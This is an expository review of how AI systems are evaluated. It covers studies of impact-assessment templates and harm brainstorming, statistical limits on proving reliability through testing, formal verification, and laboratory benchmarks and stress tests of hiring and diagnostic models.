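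Few researchers have compared the harms listed in impact assessments with the harms that later occurred. *A Scoping Study of Evaluation Practices for Responsible AI Tools* (2024) found that evaluations mostly test whether a tool is easy to use, and that only four publications directly discussed whether a tool was effective. In *Co-designing an AI Impact Assessment Report Template* (2024), for example, Bogucka, Constantinides and colleagues asked 13 practitioners and compliance experts whether a finished report was complete and broad, but a report can look complete and still omit a harm that later occurs.

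Four experiments since 2023 come closer to an answer by looking at which harms people think of.

### What a template brings to mind

In *Assessing AI Impact Assessments*, Johnson and Heidari (2023) tested templates from the Canadian government, the US government's Chief Information Officers Council and Microsoft. In March 2023, 38 students in a university course on AI and society worked in small teams, and each team filled in one template during an 80-minute class. The students played the roles of a machine-learning scientist, a product manager and a representative of users. Their imaginary product was a lifelike video chatbot, intended either for general use or for first-round job interviews. Just before and just after the exercise, each student listed three issues for the developers to address and chose the most urgent of seven values, such as fairness, safety and privacy.

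Half of the students chose a different value the second time. This is weak evidence that the templates caused the changes, because every student used one, and 80 minutes of discussion alone might have led as many students to change their choice.

The differences between templates are more informative. After the exercise, five students listed stereotyping as a top concern, and all five had used the Microsoft template, which prompts for it. Several users of the US template worried about children, and only that template has a question about effects on people under 18. Johnson and Heidari ran no significance tests. If five of the 38 students were picked at random, the chance that all five would be among the 14 who used the Microsoft template is about 1 in 250. But teammates influence each other, so the five answers may reflect only two conversations, and the evidence is weaker than that figure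 suggests.

If the pattern is real, the choice of questions matters a great deal, because assessors may never list a harm that the template leaves out. One student complained that the Canadian template had not made the team think about which groups the system could hurt most. The templates did prompt some concerns that nobody had listed beforehand, such as job losses and the need for audit trails.

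One student pointed out that the mitigation questions used in Canada's scoring are about whether a procedure exists and don't specify what it must contain. Another wanted to go back over a first draft to see which answers would lower the score.

In *Farsight*, Wang, Kulkarni and colleagues (2024) tested whether people get better at finding harms on their own. Farsight is a panel that appears beside the window where a developer writes instructions for a language model. It shows news reports about failures of similar products. It also lists possible uses, affected people and harms, which an AI model suggests and the developer can edit.

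Forty-two Google employees each spent up to ten minutes listing harms from an email summariser without help. They then used one of three aids to assess a filter for toxic text, and afterwards spent up to ten minutes listing harms from an article summariser, again without help. Fourteen people used Farsight, 14 used a simpler version of it, and 14 used a document that combined Microsoft's guide to imagining harms with a published list of harm types.

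On average, Farsight users named 2.42 more harms in the last task than in the first, and users of the simpler version named 3.00 more. People given the document, the aid most like an official template, named 0.14 fewer. Wang and colleagues suspect that the document tired some of them out. Participants did the last task right after using their aid, so the experiment does not show whether the gains from Farsight would last.

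The participants also changed how they looked for harms. At first, most started from ways the software could fail, much as an analyst does in FMEA. Afterwards, more started from who would use the product and why. Farsight users in particular thought more about knock-on effects and harms from a product that works as intended, such as students using it to cheat on homework.

### Whether the extra harms matter

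A longer list of harms is useful only if the added harms are real dangers. Wang and colleagues collected 989 harms and had three of seven raters judge the likelihood and severity of each. Four of the raters were study authors, but the rating sheets did not show which aid a participant had used. None of the aids significantly changed the average ratings.

However, this does not establish that the extra harms were as good as the others, because the raters barely agreed. Their agreement was 0.14 for likelihood and 0.09 for severity, on a scale where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect agreement. For example, three raters put the likelihood that a wrong summary would damage a journalist's reputation at 1, 3 and 4 out of 4. This much disagreement could easily hide a real change in quality. It also casts doubt on the likelihood and severity ratings in ordinary assessments, since these raters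 all had experience in the field.

Govers, Šćepanović and Quercia (2026), in *When and How AI Should Assist Brainstorming for AI Impact Assessment*, studied teams instead of individuals. They held ten workshops with 54 participants, and half of the teams had an AI assistant that could offer hints, group the team's notes and find related incidents. Some teams assessed a chatbot companion for emotional support, and others assessed a system for allocating donor kidneys. The table shows how many ideas the teams produced.

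| Type of idea | Chatbot, without AI | Chatbot, with AI | Kidneys, without AI | Kidneys, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benefits | 29 | 68 | 27 | 33 |
| Risks | 80 | 96 | 42 | 46 |
| Mitigations | 54 | 78 | 29 | 59 |
| Total | 163 | 242 | 98 | 138 |

For the chatbot, teams with AI produced 48% more ideas, but about half of the extra ideas were benefits, and the number of risks rose by only 20%. For the kidney system, they produced 41% more ideas. (The paper's text gives 22%, which matches the increase in benefits alone.) Most of these extra ideas were mitigations, and the teams with AI found just four more risks.

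Five people then rated each idea. For the chatbot, ideas from teams with AI scored higher on six of eight measures, including plausibility, the severity of risks and the effectiveness of mitigations. For the kidney system, their ideas scored higher only on how specific the risks were to that system and how effective the mitigations were.

Govers and colleagues conclude that AI is most helpful when a team knows enough to build on its suggestions. This is plausible, but the raters worked in law or AI engineering and may not have recognised a good idea about transplants. The assistant also ran on GPT-4.1, a 2025 model, and a current model might be more useful for a medical question.

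The 54 participants formed only ten teams, one per workshop. Each team tested a different combination of system, brainstorming method and AI help, with six combinations for the chatbot and four for the kidney system. The chatbot result compares three teams with three others, and the kidney result compares two with two, so a single unusually productive team could account for much of the difference.

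The AI assistant also made participants less anxious about the chatbot and more willing to recommend it to a friend (2.74 out of 5, compared with 1.97 for those without AI). Johnson and Heidari's students instead became more worried about generative AI, with their average concern rising from 4.00 to 4.32 out of 5. Neither change is evidence of how safe a product is, but a team that feels reassured after an assessment may approve a product too easily.

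### Staff who see no need for an assessment

People who volunteer for such studies may care more about the subject than most of their colleagues do. In *I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model* ("RAI" stands for responsible AI), Nahar, Yang and colleagues (2025) set out to study people who care less. The researchers first spent about 22 hours observing meetings and working sessions at an organisation that had a governance team, training and assessment templates. Staff largely ignored the templates. One team filled them in afterwards, and only to show clients that it had complied. When the researchers asked a data scientist about possible concerns with a project, the data scientist immediately answered that there were none.

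The researchers then ran an experiment with 29 practitioners from various organisations, only five of whom were already advocates of this kind of work. Each participant looked for harms in their own project, first without help and then with two short AI-written stories about how the project could hurt someone. Some participants, chosen at random, got ordinary stories written from a single prompt. The others got stories from a longer process designed to make them concrete, severe and surprising. In one story from the longer process, maintenance software gives low priority to a rarely used lift, which then breaks down and traps the disabled employee who depends on it.

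| Average per participant | Ordinary stories | Vivid stories |
|---|---|---|
| Minutes on the first task, without stories | 7.5 | 5.4 |
| Minutes on the second task, with stories | 8.3 | 16.6 |
| Harms found in the first task | 1.46 | 1.31 |
| Harms found in the second task | 1.31 | 2.31 |
| New categories of harm in the second task | 0.31 | 1.38 |

The task without stories always came first, so practice or tiredness may explain some of the change within each group. The comparison between the two groups is more reliable, because both had their stories in the second task. But the extra minutes include reading time, and one participant spent 31 minutes working through five stories.

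The count of new categories has a different weakness. Nahar and colleagues developed the vivid stories from a list of fairness harms, drawn partly from the same earlier work that supplied the categories for the count. A participant could therefore gain a category just by accepting what a story suggested. Accepting the suggestion is useful if the danger is real, but the process selected stories for surprise and severity without estimating likelihood, so a team that relied on them might neglect common accidents while preparing for dramatic ones.

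Two months later, the researchers asked 25 of the participants what they had done since, and nine replied. The six who had read vivid stories described changes such as stricter checks on training data, while the three who had read ordinary stories reported little or no action. These are only nine people's accounts of their own behaviour, but the other three experiments did not follow up with participants at all.

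### From harms listed to harms prevented

None of the four experiments followed a system into use. A harm therefore counts the same regardless of whether or when it would have happened, and a team gets full credit for identifying a harm even if it does nothing about it. Farsight offered no help with mitigation, and one participant warned that people have an "empathy quota" that such alerts could use up.

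The harms people list can differ considerably from the harms that occur. *The AI Model Risk Catalog* (Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues, 2025) compares the risks listed in model cards, the documents that developers publish alongside AI models, with 869 incidents in a public database. Developers wrote mostly about technical limitations, safety and bias, and much less about malicious use and misinformation, which accounted for the largest share of incidents. But the cards and the incidents mostly concern different systems, so the comparison cannot show whether a particular developer failed to foresee a particular harm.

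*Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) matched incidents to the companies involved and, for 1,901 incidents, checked whether the company had already disclosed that type of AI risk to US investors. Companies had done so in 45% of cases overall, including 62% of system failures, such as errors and security breaches, but only 1% of harms to society, such as disinformation or damage to news media. Companies write these filings to warn investors about financial risks, so the low figure does not mean that an impact assessment would have missed the same harms. The same method could be applied to impact assessments because they also contain dated predictions that researchers can compare with later events.

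Such a comparison would still not measure prevention. Suppose a hospital's assessment predicts that the data feed to its sepsis alarm will freeze, and engineers add a check that prevents this from harming anyone. The prediction would then look wrong in the incident records, even though the assessment had worked. To distinguish a harm that someone prevented from one that would never have happened, researchers need to compare the hospital with similar ones that did not do the assessment.

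### A study that could measure prevention

An experiment could use 60 hospitals that are about to install the same sepsis alarm. Researchers would pick 30 at random to carry out a full impact assessment. Staff at the other 30 would spend the same number of hours discussing the risks without a template, so that the researchers could separate the effect of the assessment from the effect of time and conversation. Before the alarm goes live, every hospital would give the researchers a dated list of the hazards it expects and the safeguards it plans.

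Over the next year, reviewers who do not know which hospitals did the assessment examine patient records and system logs at all 60. They should not rely on staff to report problems, because an assessment may teach staff to notice and report more of them, which would make the assessed hospitals look worse. The results for three hazards might look like this:

| Hazard | Assessed hospitals that listed it | Assessed hospitals where it occurred | Other hospitals where it occurred |
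|---|---|---|---|
| Data feed freezes and nobody notices | 27 of 30 | 2 of 30 | 9 of 30 |
| Alert disappears before a nurse answers it | 21 of 30 | 8 of 30 | 8 of 30 |
| Nurses skip routine checks because the alarm is silent | 4 of 30 | 11 of 30 | 12 of 30 |

In this invented example, the assessment probably prevented some frozen feeds. Most assessed hospitals foresaw the disappearing alerts but did not prevent them, and few foresaw the skipped checks. If the experiment had only counted the harms on each list, the assessment would have appeared successful for both frozen feeds and disappearing alerts.

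The study would be expensive, and it would need far more hospitals to detect a difference in rare outcomes such as deaths caused by the alarm. Where the law requires an assessment, researchers could not leave it out, but they could compare two versions, such as an official template with and without vivid stories.

In Canada, where federal departments' assessments are public, a cheaper first step would be to compare the older ones with later complaints, appeals and audits of the same systems. This could identify harms that the questionnaire regularly misses, and the government could then add questions about them. Without a comparison group, it would not show how many harms the assessments prevented.

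## How much testing is enough: the statistical argument

A written assessment can list the ways a system might fail, but finding out how often it fails requires testing. Serious errors should be rare in any system worth buying, so a test may well finish without one. How much that result proves depends mainly on how many cases were tested.

### The rule of three

Suppose a system fails on a fraction *p* of cases, and testers pick each test case independently from the kind of cases it will meet in use. The chance that it gets one case right is 1 − *p*, and the chance that it gets *n* right in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. A system with a high failure rate is unlikely to manage a long clean run. By convention, statisticians rule out any failure rate that would give such a run less than 5% of the time. The highest rate they can't rule out is therefore the solution of

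(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, so *p* is about 3/*n*. This 95% upper bound on the failure rate is called the rule of three. The 95% means that, in the long run, at most about one test in 20 will give a bound that is too low. It does not mean that this particular system's failure rate has a 95% chance of being below the bound, because that chance also depends on how good the system was likely to be before testing.

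| Cases tested without a failure | 95% upper bound | Errors this allows in 100,000 decisions |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5.8% | 5,800 |
| 300 | 1% | 1,000 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 300 |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 30 |
| 100,000 | 0.003% | 3 |

Software that gets all 1,000 of a benefits office's test cases right could still make 300 wrong decisions in its next 100,000. If 50 of the test cases came from disabled applicants, the upper bound on the error rate for that group is about 6%, which is 20 times the overall bound of 0.3%. Lowering it to 0.3% would take 1,000 cases from disabled applicants. The office would have to seek them out or collect about 20,000 cases at random.

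The same problem arises when only some cases can reveal an error. On the first hospital ward in the sepsis example, 50 of 1,000 patients develop sepsis. An alarm that caught all 50 would have had only 50 chances to miss a case, so its true miss rate could still be as high as 6%. A seller who advertises "no missed cases in 1,000 patients" is using the wrong denominator, because the other 950 patients had no sepsis to detect.

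Real systems usually make some errors in testing. With one error, the 3 in the formula becomes about 4.7; with two, about 6.3; and with three, about 7.8.

### How many miles a driverless car would need

*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock for the research organisation RAND, applied this arithmetic to driverless cars. Human drivers in the United States had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. Driverless cars would have to cover 275 million miles (3 divided by that rate) without a death to show, at 95% confidence, that they are no more deadly than human drivers. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to cover that distance.

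Even a car that is safer than a human driver could easily fail this test. A car exactly as safe as a human driver has a 5% chance of covering 275 million miles without a death, and one that is 20% safer has a 9% chance. A car with a tenth of the death rate of human drivers would still fail about a quarter of the time.

Showing that self-driving cars are safer than human drivers takes far more driving, because the test has to distinguish two similar rates. The table compares the expected number of deaths from human drivers with the number from cars that are 20% safer. The last column gives the standard deviation for the safer cars, which measures how much their number of deaths would vary by chance.

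| Miles driven | Deaths with human drivers | Deaths with cars 20% safer | Typical variation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 275 million | 3.0 | 2.4 | 1.5 |
| 5 billion | 55 | 44 | 6.6 |
| 11.3 billion | 123 | 99 | 9.9 |

At 275 million miles, chance variation is much larger than the difference between the two groups. The difference grows in proportion to the distance, but the variation grows only with the square root of the distance, so the difference eventually becomes the larger of the two. At 5 billion miles, a test of the safer cars has about an even chance of producing a statistically significant result. Kalra and Paddock calculate that raising that chance to 80% would take just over 11 billion miles, or 518 years for the fleet of 100. If the cars were only 5% safer instead of 20%, it would take 215 billion miles. A difference a quarter of the size requires 16 times the distance, and the higher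 death rate adds some variation, which increases the distance further.

Americans together drive 11 billion miles in less than a day and a half, so cars in mass use would produce this evidence quickly. But about 99 people would die in the process even if the cars were safer, and more if they were not. (The section on trials in live use covers the actual crash records of driverless cars.)

The human benchmark is also uncertain. Kalra and Paddock note that the US traffic death rate fell from 1.73 per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013, and that their figure includes motorcycles, which have a far higher death rate. A self-driving car that matches the average driver of 2013 may be less safe than the average driver of a newer car.

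### Failures too rare to test for

Engineers faced a harder version of the problem in aircraft control. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) examined systems allowed to fail at most once in 10 million to once in a billion missions, each lasting one to ten hours. At one failure per billion ten-hour missions, the average time to a failure is about 10 billion hours. Testers running a single copy would wait over a million years on average to see a failure, and with 10,000 copies they would still wait about 114 years.

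The NASA engineers then considered two shortcuts. One was to plot how the failure rate falls as programmers fix the bugs they find, then extend the line. In one experimental program, the chance of failure per input fell from 98% after the first fix to 0.08% after the sixth. If that trend continued, the program would reach the required level after 23 fixes, but finding the 23rd bug would take about 340,000 years.

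The other shortcut was to have separate teams write several versions of a program and let the versions vote. If two versions each fail on one input in 10,000, and they fail independently, both will fail on one input in 100 million. However, some inputs are hard for every team. If the second version fails on 1% of the inputs where the first fails, both will fail on one input in a million, which is 100 times as often. Butler and Finelli argue that experiments can't establish independence at such low failure rates, because joint failures are too rare to observe. Two AI models trained on similar data are also unlikely to fail independently.

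Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, similarly argue that the reliability critical software needs is often close to or beyond what engineers can achieve, and even more often beyond what they can demonstrate. In a later paper, *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, Littlewood calls the levels of reliability that anyone can claim with scientific justification "relatively modest".

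Measuring software reliability can still be useful, since these results concern extremely low failure rates. In *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, Ashmore (2014) shows that measurement is possible in at least one meaningful case, but warns that standards are unlikely to require it because it is impractical in many others. Developers who merely follow the standard may then miss chances to reduce risk.

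Testing also takes less time when testers can run inputs faster than they arrive in use. Butler and Finelli calculate that if a program receives one input a day in use, and testers can run each input in a tenth of a second, the million years of testing shrink to 1.3 years. A lender's scoring model is closer to this program than to a flight controller, since a computer can score thousands of old applications in minutes. But someone still has to know the right answer to each case. If an expert needs 20 minutes to review a benefit claim, checking 100,000 test cases would take about 20 years of full-time work.

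### Ways to get by with fewer tests

#### Adding what people knew beforehand

The rule of three assumes no prior knowledge of the system. In practice, engineers have reviewed its design, tested its parts and seen how similar products performed. Bayesian statistics can combine this knowledge with test results. The analyst starts with a belief about the failure rate, called a prior, and updates it as evidence arrives. This is risky because an optimistic prior can produce almost any answer.

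*Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) starts from the limited beliefs an expert can state and makes pessimistic assumptions about the rest. Suppose an expert is 99% sure that a system fails on no more than 1 use in 10,000. The most pessimistic reading is that the system fails on 1 use in 10,000 if the expert is right, and on every use if the expert is wrong. The chance that it fails on its next use is then 0.99 × 0.0001 + 0.01 × 1, or about 1 in 99, and nearly all of that comes from the 1% doubt.

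Testing reduces this doubt quickly, because a system that always fails will not pass even one test. After 1,000 tests without a failure, the worst remaining possibility is a system that fails about once in 900 uses but passed them all by luck. The table shows the results for experts with different levels of confidence. For comparison, the last row shows the result without an expert, starting from the assumption that every failure rate from 0 to 100% is equally likely.

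| Confidence that the rate is at most 1 in 10,000 | Chance of failure on the next use, before testing | After 1,000 clean tests |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 1 in 99 | 1 in 9,600 |
| 90% | 1 in 10 | 1 in 7,200 |
| 50% | 1 in 2 | 1 in 2,600 |
| No expert | 1 in 2 | 1 in 1,000 |

The gain is large, but most of it comes from the expert's judgment, because a thousand tests alone could never establish a rate of 1 in 10,000. The method therefore assumes that the expert's confidence is justified and is not based on the same tests the analyst is about to add. Experts may also disagree, as the raters did in Wang and colleagues' study of harms.

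A researcher who had reworked the RAND calculation in this way defended the approach in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a post on a mailing list for safety engineers. The researcher argued that RAND was unrealistic to treat the car as a sealed box, because nobody would build one without precautions that give some confidence before it drives. But the researcher also conceded that strong claims remain hard to prove, and that confidence after safe driving "depends heavily" on the confidence beforehand.

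#### Counting less severe events

Crashes are far more common than deaths, so it takes fewer miles to test for them. Kalra and Paddock calculate that 1.6 million miles without a crash would be enough to show that a car's reported crash rate is no higher than that of human drivers. Bishop (2016), in *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take*, reads the figure from RAND's graph as about 1 million miles, which 100 cars could cover in a year by driving 10,000 miles each. Bishop argues that crashes may be the better measure, since seat belts and airbags will continue to keep many of them from being fatal.

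This assumes that a driverless car's crashes are as deadly as a human driver's. Human drivers have about 174 reported crashes for each death. Suppose a driverless car had half as many crashes per mile because it avoided bumps in car parks, but one in 60 of its crashes killed someone. It would cause about 1.6 deaths per 100 million miles, 45% more than human drivers, but would look twice as safe if judged only by its crash rate.

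Thomas (2016), in *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take*, replied that the cars must also drive in the same range of conditions as the human drivers, and encounter each condition as often. A million miles driven only in dry, sunny weather would not meet this requirement.

The same approach could be useful outside driving. A hospital could count late alerts as well as deaths, if it had evidence that the two rise and fall together.

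#### Concentrating on hard cases

Kalra and Paddock also suggest simulations and tests of particular scenarios, which can stage dangerous situations much more often than they happen on the road. Suppose a child runs into the road on one drive in 1,000. If a car handles 1,000 such scenes without a failure, its failure rate in them is at most 0.3%. Since these scenes occur on only one drive in 1,000, they add at most three failures per million drives. It would take a million ordinary drives to reach the same bound.

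For this to work, the testers must know how often the scene occurs in real traffic, and the staged version must be as difficult as the real one. They also need separate evidence about the other 999 drives. If they have tested only 1,000 ordinary drives, the bound for those is again 0.3%, or 3,000 failures per million, so better results on the scenes with children barely lower the overall bound. Testing hard cases helps most when engineers have good reasons to believe that the easy ones are safe and know which cases are hard, but they may overlook the one that will cause the first death.

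### What makes the calculation wrong

All these calculations assume that the test cases resemble those that arise in use, that they are independent of one another, and that the system stays the same. Each assumption can easily fail for an AI system.

Distribution shift violates the first assumption. The benefits office's bound of 0.3% applied to a mix of cases in which 5% of applicants were disabled. In an office where the share is 40%, a failure rate of 6% in that group would by itself produce errors in 2.4% of all cases, eight times the tested bound. The office can correct for this if it knows the new mix and has enough cases from each group, but it cannot correct for a type of applicant who never appeared in the test.

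Correlated failures reduce the number of independent trials. A test might use 1,000 X-ray images from 20 patients, 50 from each. If failures depend on something about the patient, such as a metal implant, the system will probably fail on all 50 of a patient's images or on none. The test then provides little more evidence than 20 trials would, and the bound is about 14%. Correlated failures can also do more harm, because 300 errors on the morning after a faulty update could overwhelm staff who might manage the same number spread over a year.

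Repeated testing can make a mediocre system look good. Suppose a provider builds 20 versions of a system, each with a true failure rate of 0.3%. Each version has a 5% chance of getting through 1,000 fresh cases without a failure, so the chance that at least one does is 64%. If the provider reports only that version, a buyer who uses the result to calculate a bound on the failure rate will be too confident in it. Using the same 1,000 cases each time is worse, because developers can adjust the next version to the mistakes they saw. A buyer should ask how many versions the provider tried, or test the final one on cases the provider has never seen.

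A model that changes after the test is, strictly speaking, a different system with no test record. Reviewers can often work out what a one-line fix to ordinary software affects, but retraining a model can alter its answers anywhere, including on cases it used to get right. The earlier record still has some value as prior evidence, but the provider has to justify how much of it carries over. Some language models give different answers to the same input even without an update, so passing a test case once doesn't guarantee passing it again.

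### Formal proof

Sampling always leaves some cases untested, but a formal proof covers all of them by reasoning about the program's instructions. Suppose a program reads item *i* from a list of ten. A tester could try many values of *i* and still miss one that makes the program read past the end of the list. But if the program checks before every read that *i* is between 1 and 10, and refuses to read otherwise, no value can cause this error. In a formal proof, a computer checks each step of such an argument.

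Until recently, formally verifying a program of useful size took experts years. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that the company's AI model Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source software libraries, in a project with the firm Theorem. Programmers already tested these libraries by fuzzing, which means feeding a program huge numbers of unusual inputs to see whether it crashes. The project reused the existing fuzz tests, but the goal was to prove that the test program finishes normally, without a crash or memory error, on any input under 64 megabytes. The number of possible inputs of that size has more than 150 million digits, so no sample could cover a noticeable share of them.

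According to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a Russian news report, the proofs run to about 180 million lines, and Claude also found and fixed hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that the work took a few weeks.

The proofs are correct, but they cover only 239 entry points, the places where a test hands data to a library. They also assume a particular type of processor, a fixed amount of memory and a program that does one thing at a time. They do not rule out other bugs in the libraries. A library that never crashes could still return the wrong answer, unless someone has also stated what the right answer is and proved that the library gives it.

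That statement is the specification, and writing it is becoming the main difficulty. Tolmach and Klaus (2026) argue in *The proof is in the spec*, a post on a verification company's blog, that AI has made proofs easier to produce, so the bottleneck is now choosing what to prove and under which assumptions.

A learned system may have no suitable specification. Nobody can write a formula that correctly determines from a patient's record whether the patient is developing sepsis. If such a formula existed, the hospital could use it in place of the model. Engineers train models on examples because they can't state the rule, and without the rule they can't prove that a model follows it. The same is true of recognising a pedestrian or predicting which applicants will repay a loan.

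Engineers can still prove narrower claims, especially about the ordinary software around a model. They could prove that the sepsis alarm displays "no recent data" whenever the latest reading is more than an hour old, or that a trading program never places more than $1 million of orders in a day. In a car, they might prove that the brakes engage whenever the vision system reports an obstacle within a certain distance, but they would have to test whether the vision system reports the obstacle.

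### Setting an acceptance criterion

An organisation can derive its acceptance criterion from the harm it is prepared to tolerate. It needs the number of uses per year and the share of errors that lead to the harm:

allowed error rate = tolerable harms per year ÷ (uses per year × share of errors that cause harm)

The rule of three then gives the smallest test that could support this rate. In these invented examples, each system handles 100,000 cases a year.

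| Task | Tolerable harm | Share of errors that cause it | Allowed error rate | Clean test cases needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sending letters to the right office | 1,000 delayed letters a year | All | 1% | 300 |
| Deciding loan applications | 100 wrongful refusals a year | All | 0.1% | 3,000 |
| Calculating drug doses | One serious injury in ten years | 1 in 10 | 0.001% | 300,000 |

An accuracy of 99.5% would be more than enough for the letters, but it would mean 50 serious injuries a year from wrong doses.

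Statistics cannot determine how much harm is tolerable, but the amount caused by the current process is a reasonable starting point, as it was for the sepsis alarm. The number of customers also matters. If 100 hospitals use the dose calculator, each may see one injury in ten years and consider it bad luck, while the calculator injures ten people a year across all of them. The provider or a regulator should therefore set a limit on the total harm across all the hospitals.

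The criterion should also state how many failures the test allows. Requiring a perfect score keeps the test short but rejects many good systems. A loan model with a true error rate of 0.02%, one-fifth of the 0.1% limit in the table, has only a 55% chance of getting through 3,000 cases without an error. If the lender instead uses about 7,750 cases and allows up to three errors, the same model has a 93% chance of passing, while a model right at the limit still has only a 5% chance. The lender must choose the number of cases and the number of allowed errors in advance. If it starts with 3,000 cases, sees an error and keeps adding cases until the result looks acceptable, a bad model has several chances to pass.

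Few hospitals could check 300,000 drug doses before first use, but a hospital could reduce the testing needed by changing how it uses the system. If a pharmacist catches 90% of the errors that would have injured someone, the requirement falls to 30,000 cases, though the hospital would need evidence that pharmacists keep catching that many once they are used to the software. The hospital could also begin with 1,000 doses a year on one ward. With the pharmacist still checking, the same limit of one injury in ten years then requires only 3,000 clean cases, and checking the doses on that ward would add evidence for a wider release. Kalra and Paddock similarly recommend pilot studies for driverless cars, with rules that regulators revise as the results come in.

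## Laboratory tests of models and systems

Once an organisation knows how many test cases it needs, it has to choose them. It can choose freely in a laboratory, because no patient, applicant or driver depends on the system's output. Testers can stage a case that a hospital sees once in ten years, repeat it a hundred times and change one detail at a time. They have four main methods, shown here for the sepsis alarm.

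| Method | What the testers do | What they learn |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on prepared cases | Run the alarm on written cases whose diagnosis experts have agreed | How often it is right on cases of that kind |
| Stress test | Remove blood results, delay readings, or enter a temperature in Fahrenheit instead of Celsius | Which faults in the data change the score |
| Simulation | Connect the alarm to a simulated ward where patients get worse until someone treats them | Whether alerts would come in time, if real wards work like the simulated one |
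| Red-teaming | Try to make the alarm fail, for example by finding record entries that keep the score low | Weaknesses that nobody had listed |

### Prepared cases and repeated tries

A benchmark is a fixed set of prepared cases with known answers. The usual score is the share of cases that a model gets right on one try. Two models that both score 97% can be quite different to work with. One may always fail on the same 3% of cases, so engineers can look for what those cases have in common and send similar ones to a person. The other may fail at random, in which case any case could go wrong, including one it handled correctly before.

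*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested for both kinds of failure with 544 questions that most people find easy, such as counting objects in a picture. The questions form 136 groups of four close variants. The five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. But when given four tries at each question, those five got all 16 answers in a group right for only 86% of the groups on average.

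If errors fell at random, a model that gets 97% of answers right would get 16 in a row only 61% of the time. The actual figure is higher because errors cluster on particular questions. Across all 18 models, roughly half of the shortfall came from questions a model always got wrong, and half from questions it got right only sometimes. One try per question isn't enough to distinguish the two.

Repeated tries can also change how two products compare. Claude Opus 5.5 was right on 91.2% of single tries and GPT-6.2 Astra on 97.8%, a gap of 6.6 percentage points. On the stricter measure, they scored 63.0% and 92.4%, a gap of 29.4 points.

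These figures don't measure error rates in ordinary work. Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one model had failed in an earlier round, so the set is unusually hard for AI. The questions aren't trivial for people either. Those who tried one from each group got 91% right, which is below the best models' single-try scores. The results are more useful for showing where to look for weaknesses. Errors in visual perception made up 73% of the wrong answers, so a benefits office that plans to have a model read photographed documents shouldn't rely on the model's results with typed text. In one group of questions, 15 of the 18 models failed on the same variant, so a second model would have been a poor check on the first.

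A benchmark also becomes less useful once its questions get into training data, because a model may then reproduce an answer from that data. Kelly and colleagues published only 112 of their questions and kept the other 432 private.

### Changing one detail at a time

In a stress test, testers change the input and check whether the output changes as it should. This works even when nobody knows the right output for any single case. For example, it may be impossible to say what score a job applicant deserves, but removing a required qualification shouldn't raise the score, and changing the surname shouldn't affect it.

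Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026), in *Can AI Judge You?*, audited hiring models this way. They took 14 job descriptions from India, in fields such as software, law and medicine, and for each had a language model write a CV that met the requirements and no more. They then made 14 variants of each CV by removing up to three required qualifications or adding up to three preferred ones. Fifteen specialists reviewed the job criteria and the intended order of the CVs, with average agreement of 81%. Four freely downloadable models judged each of the 210 CVs 20 times.

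The results depended heavily on the form of the question:

- When the researchers asked for a yes or no, MiniMax-M3 shortlisted every version of a software engineer's CV, including one with three required qualifications missing. Its average score for that version had fallen from 72 to 59.5 out of 100, so the model registered the difference but the yes-or-no answer hid it.
- When they asked whether each qualification was present, MiniMax-M3 detected only 26% of the missing required ones. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the best of the four, detected 87%.
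- When they asked which of two CVs was stronger, all four models favoured the one that came second. Two of them chose the stronger CV less than half the time when it came first.

Numerical scores reflected changes in qualifications best, but the same score reflected different standards in different models. The cutoff that best matched a model's own yes-or-no decisions was 53 for MiniMax-M3 and 73 for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. An employer that kept a cutoff of 60 when it switched between these models would unintentionally change its hiring standard.

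The researchers also put different names on identical CVs. On average, they found no statistically significant difference in scores between surnames associated with India's disadvantaged castes and tribes and other surnames. Individual scores could still differ sharply, as when GPT-OSS-120B gave one weakened CV 55 points under the name Pooja Nadar and 78 under the name Pooja Duraisamy. Roy and colleagues picked such examples after seeing the results, and other pairs differed in the opposite direction, so the examples are better evidence of erratic scoring than of caste bias. In either case, an applicant who loses 23 points because of a surname has a fair complaint, and an audit that reports only group averages would miss such differences.

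The study's main lesson for employers is that they have to test the whole configured system, including its instructions, answer format and cutoff, for the jobs they are filling, because a model can't be ready for hiring in general. Even then, these tests show only whether the system follows the stated requirements, not whether the candidates it selects would do better at work. Real CVs are also messier than ones written by a language model.

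### Simulated patients

Prepared cases usually give the system all the information at once. In a simulation, the system must act, see what happens and act again, which is closer to how a doctor or driver works.

Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) announced results for MAI-DxO, a diagnostic system that coordinates several AI agents that propose diagnoses, order tests and challenge one another. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori et al., 2025) describes the first version of the simulation used to test the system. The doctor or AI system being tested starts with a short summary of a published case. A separate AI model has the full case file and reveals a finding only in response to a question or a test order. If the file doesn't contain the result of a test, this model invents a plausible one.

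On very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, MAI-DxO reached the right diagnosis 83% of the time, compared with 36% for physicians with reference materials. On more typical emergency cases, the figures were 80% and 47%.

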